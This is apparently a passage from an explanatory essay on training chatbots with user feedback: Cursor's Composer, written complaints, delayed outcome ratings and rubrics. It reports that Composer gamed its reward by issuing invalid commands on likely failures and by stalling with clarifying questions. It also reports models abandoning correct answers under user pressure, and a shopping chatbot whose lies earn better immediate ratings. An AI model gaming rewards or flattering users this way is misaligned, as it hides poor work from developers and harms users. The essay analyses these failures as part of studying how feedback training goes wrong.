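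Programmers can often test the code a chatbot gives them, and what they do with it is a form of feedback. The code editor Cursor has its own coding model, Composer. Its developers train it on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report an A/B test in which the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent.

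The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3 per cent faster, which could itself have reduced complaints. But keeping an edit is better evidence of quality than a heart, because a programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes.

Cursor also trained its autocomplete model on users' live reactions. It reports that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing a fifth fewer. An annotator reading suggestions one at a time would struggle to teach a model when to make one, because whether a suggestion is worth the interruption depends on what the programmer is doing.

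Composer also learned to game the reward. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Meta had the opposite problem, since its predictors of user reactions scored clarifying questions too low. At both companies, the distortion came from how the reward treated replies that users had no chance or no reason to judge.

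Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that each attempted hack works like a bug report. Their argument is convincing for code that visibly fails, but code that works despite a security hole could count as a success for years.

### The dispute over written feedback

Many users who never use a rating button say what was wrong in their next message. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the messages in WildChat and found that 26.5 per cent tried an earlier request again and included some feedback. Only 1.25 per cent were praise. The definition of feedback is generous, since it counts users who merely refine their request, but 26.5 per cent is still far more than the 0.6 per cent of replies that Google's developers rated.

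*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) searched a million conversations and extracted more than 170,000 remarks in which users gave feedback. After training on these remarks, a model beat its earlier version in up to 79 per cent of test cases.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reported less encouraging results. The researchers took questions whose answers had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o mini answer them again, once from scratch and once using the complaint. A reward model that was given the complaint scored the answer that used it higher only 48 per cent of the time. When the reward model was given only the original question, the figure fell to 19 per cent.

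They then trained two small models on the new answers. On a test of 80 short questions, using the complaints raised the score in three of four comparisons. On a test with longer, more detailed questions, it lowered the score in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they suggest is that the models learned to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions.

Praise was a poor guide too. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in one of the two collections many came from users who tried to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

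Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who also wrote the 2024 paper, reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that the feedback was useful and the evaluation was at fault. They took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts and planted four types of error in them, giving 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, they removed the word "inactive" from an instruction to delete inactive users from a database, so it would have deleted everyone. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a message explaining how to fix the error. The researchers did the same with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

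| Faulty answers | Model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small (Qwen3-8B) | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% |

The paper's tables give slightly different figures for the small model on planted errors, a rise from 49.2 to 80.8 per cent, but the gain is more than 30 points with either set.

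An AI judge often missed the improvement. When it compared the large model's two attempts at fixing a planted error, it picked the one written without feedback in 37.8 per cent of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the attempt with feedback had fixed the problem and the attempt without it had not. In these cases, the judge picked the large model's fixed answer 54.6 per cent of the time for planted errors and 34 per cent of the time for real complaints.

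When an original answer and its corrupted copy differed only in the errors, the judge chose the original at least 96 per cent of the time. It seems to have missed the errors, much as human raters do, when the two answers also differed in tone and layout. Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, was also less accurate on errors it could not fix without help (72.2 per cent) than on those it could fix alone (87.7 per cent).

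This reply is strong for the planted errors, because the researchers knew what was wrong and human checks of whether an error had been fixed agreed well with the AI's verdicts (a kappa of 0.81). Agreement was much lower for the real complaints (0.24), where "resolved" meant only that the new answer addressed the complaint. A model that has read the complaint has an advantage on that measure, even if the complaint was mistaken.

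Much real feedback also applies to only one person. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan, but the next person who asks for pasta may want bacon. An AI filter classified only 47.9 per cent of the real complaints as ones that should apply to everyone asking the same question, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only those. This also helps to explain the 19 per cent in the earlier paper, since a reward model given only the request for pasta has no basis for scoring the vegan version higher.

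The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that an accurate complaint helps a model fix the answer the complaint is about, and that AI judges can miss the improvement. They didn't train a model on the complaints. The earlier paper reports mixed results from such training, but its tests also relied on an AI judge, so they may understate the benefit, though nobody knows by how much.

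### Why a reason is worth more than a thumbs-down

If one line of a 16-line program is wrong, a thumbs-down doesn't show which one. The comment "line 7 is wrong" identifies the line, and "line 7 is wrong because the list starts at zero" also indicates how to fix it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much each level of detail helps, using some of their planted errors.

| What the model learned from the feedback | Large model fixed | Small model fixed |
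|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Knowing only that the answer was wrong, which is about what a thumbs-down conveys, gave roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction.

All the feedback in this test was true, but real users also object to correct answers. Seo and colleagues found that models abandoned a right answer about a fifth of the time when the user favoured a wrong one. A written reason has another advantage here, because a company can check it, for example by finding out whether the list starts at zero. A thumbs-down alone gives the company no claim to check.

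A written complaint can also show which words in an answer were at fault. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this to train a model without any reward model. They show the model the user's follow-up and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its earlier answer. Each word then gets the score

A = log( probability of the word given the follow-up / probability without it )

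and training makes words with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. If the objection cuts the probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05 (invented figures), the continuation scores log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, while "YES" keeps a score near zero. A thumbs-down would count against the whole reply, including the part that was right.

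An irrelevant follow-up, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. However, the gains were modest. After training on 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback, Qwen3-8B's win rate on a test of general helpfulness rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, it rose to 50.7 per cent, and the model's score for mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

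Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. The method also changes the model quickly. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the retrained model beat the original more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges. This speed is useful when the feedback concerns style, but it could be harmful if a user spends 50 messages objecting to accurate medical advice.

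### Training on follow-up messages

Companies can limit the harm from biased ratings by rewording questions, by subtracting a reward for agreement or, as Meta does, by using thumbs ratings only to rank candidate replies. A more ambitious approach is to train on a better signal. Jin and colleagues had a model use the user's remarks to rewrite answers that had drawn a follow-up, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer each rewrite to the original.

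OpenAI's o3 judged the models' answers against ChatGPT's original answers to real users. The untrained model won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons and the trained one won 52.0 per cent, but a model trained on rewrites made without the users' remarks won 46.3 per cent. The remarks therefore account for less than a third of the gain, and most of the rest came from practice on real requests. On two standard tests, the remarks added about one point or less. These comparisons may undervalue the remarks if AI judges overlook improvements that come from feedback.

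Jin and colleagues measured a gain of 23.4 points on the test with real users' requests after removing poor rewrites, compared with 2.5 points when they used all the rewrites. They did much of the filtering with a reward model, rejecting rewrites that scored below the original. Any bias toward agreement in that reward model would therefore remain in the training data.

They also tested feedback on mathematics, using simulated users who pointed to a faulty step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. This shows that a model can learn from knowing where an error is. The experiment didn't test whether real users can find errors, because the simulated users relied on human annotators' labels of which steps were wrong.

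Users' follow-up messages reveal preferences that heart reactions don't. An AI model inferred from the chat histories of 5,000 WildChat users that 84.5 per cent preferred a serious, professional tone and 4.9 per cent a casual, friendly one, whereas training on heart reactions had made Meta's assistant bubblier. The two groups of users may simply differ, since WildChat's probably used chatbots more for work than Meta's did, but the contrast is a reason not to treat heart reactions as a measure of which style users prefer in general.

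Users' follow-up messages make it clearer than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings what the user disliked, and they come from people who might never click a rating button. But they don't correct for users' false beliefs. A parent who is sure that sugar makes children hyperactive will object to an accurate reply saying it doesn't.

### Ratings given after the consequences are known

A user's opinion of advice can change once they have acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares training on ratings given at the end of a chat with training on ratings given after the outcome is known. Its main test uses a shopping assistant like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. Customers need a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but can't see which products have it.

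In their scoring, buying an unsuitable product is worth −1, buying nothing 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product 1. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K and the shop has none. If the chatbot falsely says that one has it, a customer who is 95 per cent convinced expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 from buying it. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and expects 0. The lie therefore looks 0.9 better than the truth at the end of the chat, but after delivery the customer is 1 point worse off than if the chatbot had told the truth.

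Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome of a purchase because waiting for real deliveries would be slow and letting people suffer from bad advice could be unethical. A language model predicts what would happen after the purchase without relying on what the chatbot told the customer. Even if the prediction is sometimes wrong, false claims can't make the predicted outcome better, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for making them.

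The researchers recruited 200 people to test the finished chatbots. Participants chatted, decided whether to buy a product and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
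| Actual value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots by their immediate ratings would have seen no real difference. Immediate ratings correlated with the actual value for the chatbot trained on outcomes, but not detectably for the other. How informative a rating is can therefore depend on the chatbot as well as the rater, and training on immediate ratings may make them less informative.

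A language model played the customers during training, so the study doesn't show how well real people's delayed ratings would work for training. The shop was also an easy case, because every buyer learned at once whether the product was suitable. In other settings, many users would never return to give a second rating. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on coding to become rarer but clearer as models take on longer tasks, since users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

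Having users rate an answer later, once they have seen the outcome, removes the advantage of answers whose promises soon prove false. It doesn't help when the outcome is invisible or misleading, as when someone takes leftover amoxicillin for flu and recovers anyway. Showing users a simulated outcome could correct this, but only if the model that predicts it is medically accurate.

### Checklists and automatic checks

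Training doesn't have to depend on users recognising a right answer if someone can establish what one looks like. Automatic checks compare an answer with a known solution or run a program's tests. For questions with no single right answer, experts can write a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should include and avoid.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies this to medicine and science, with 7 to 20 items per question. Each item is labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A simple way to turn such a list into a reward is

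reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

For the question about leftover amoxicillin, a list might give 5 points for explaining that antibiotics don't work on flu, 4 for not encouraging their use, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 1 for ways to ease the symptoms. Whatever the user believes, a friendly reply that recommends five days of amoxicillin, plenty of rest and hot drinks would score 1 out of 13, and a correct reply that leaves out only the rest and hot drinks would score 12.

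*Rubrics as Rewards* had AI models write rubrics from reference answers because rubrics written by people are scarce in these fields. A mistake in a reference answer could therefore end up in the reward. When an AI model also does the grading, its own biases may affect the score. A general rubric also can't include what only the user knows, such as an allergy they forgot to mention.

Automatic checks are harder to sway, but they cover less. A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem will accept bad reasoning that reaches the right number. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that penalises such reasoning. It also cites an experiment in which combining automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Wen and colleagues' results also support using more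 than one measure, since rewarding only correctness left their model's explanations unconvincing.

User ratings could supply part of what the checks leave out. A company could give an answer no reward if it fails a factual check, and otherwise use the approval rate. Ratings would then decide between answers that are both correct, where a preference for the clearer or friendlier one does little harm. In the invented example from the theory of training, users with a false belief approved of 70 per cent of agreeing answers and 50 per cent of corrections. If the check catches a share c of the agreeing answers and passes every correction, the average rewards are

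agreeing answers = 0.7 × (1 − c)

corrections = 0.5

so corrections have the higher average once c passes 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

That is enough only for mild training. An answer that agrees with the user and slips past the check still earns 0.7, and stronger training would push the model toward whatever type of error the check misses. Written complaints can help find these gaps, because some users who follow the bad advice will come back and say what went wrong.
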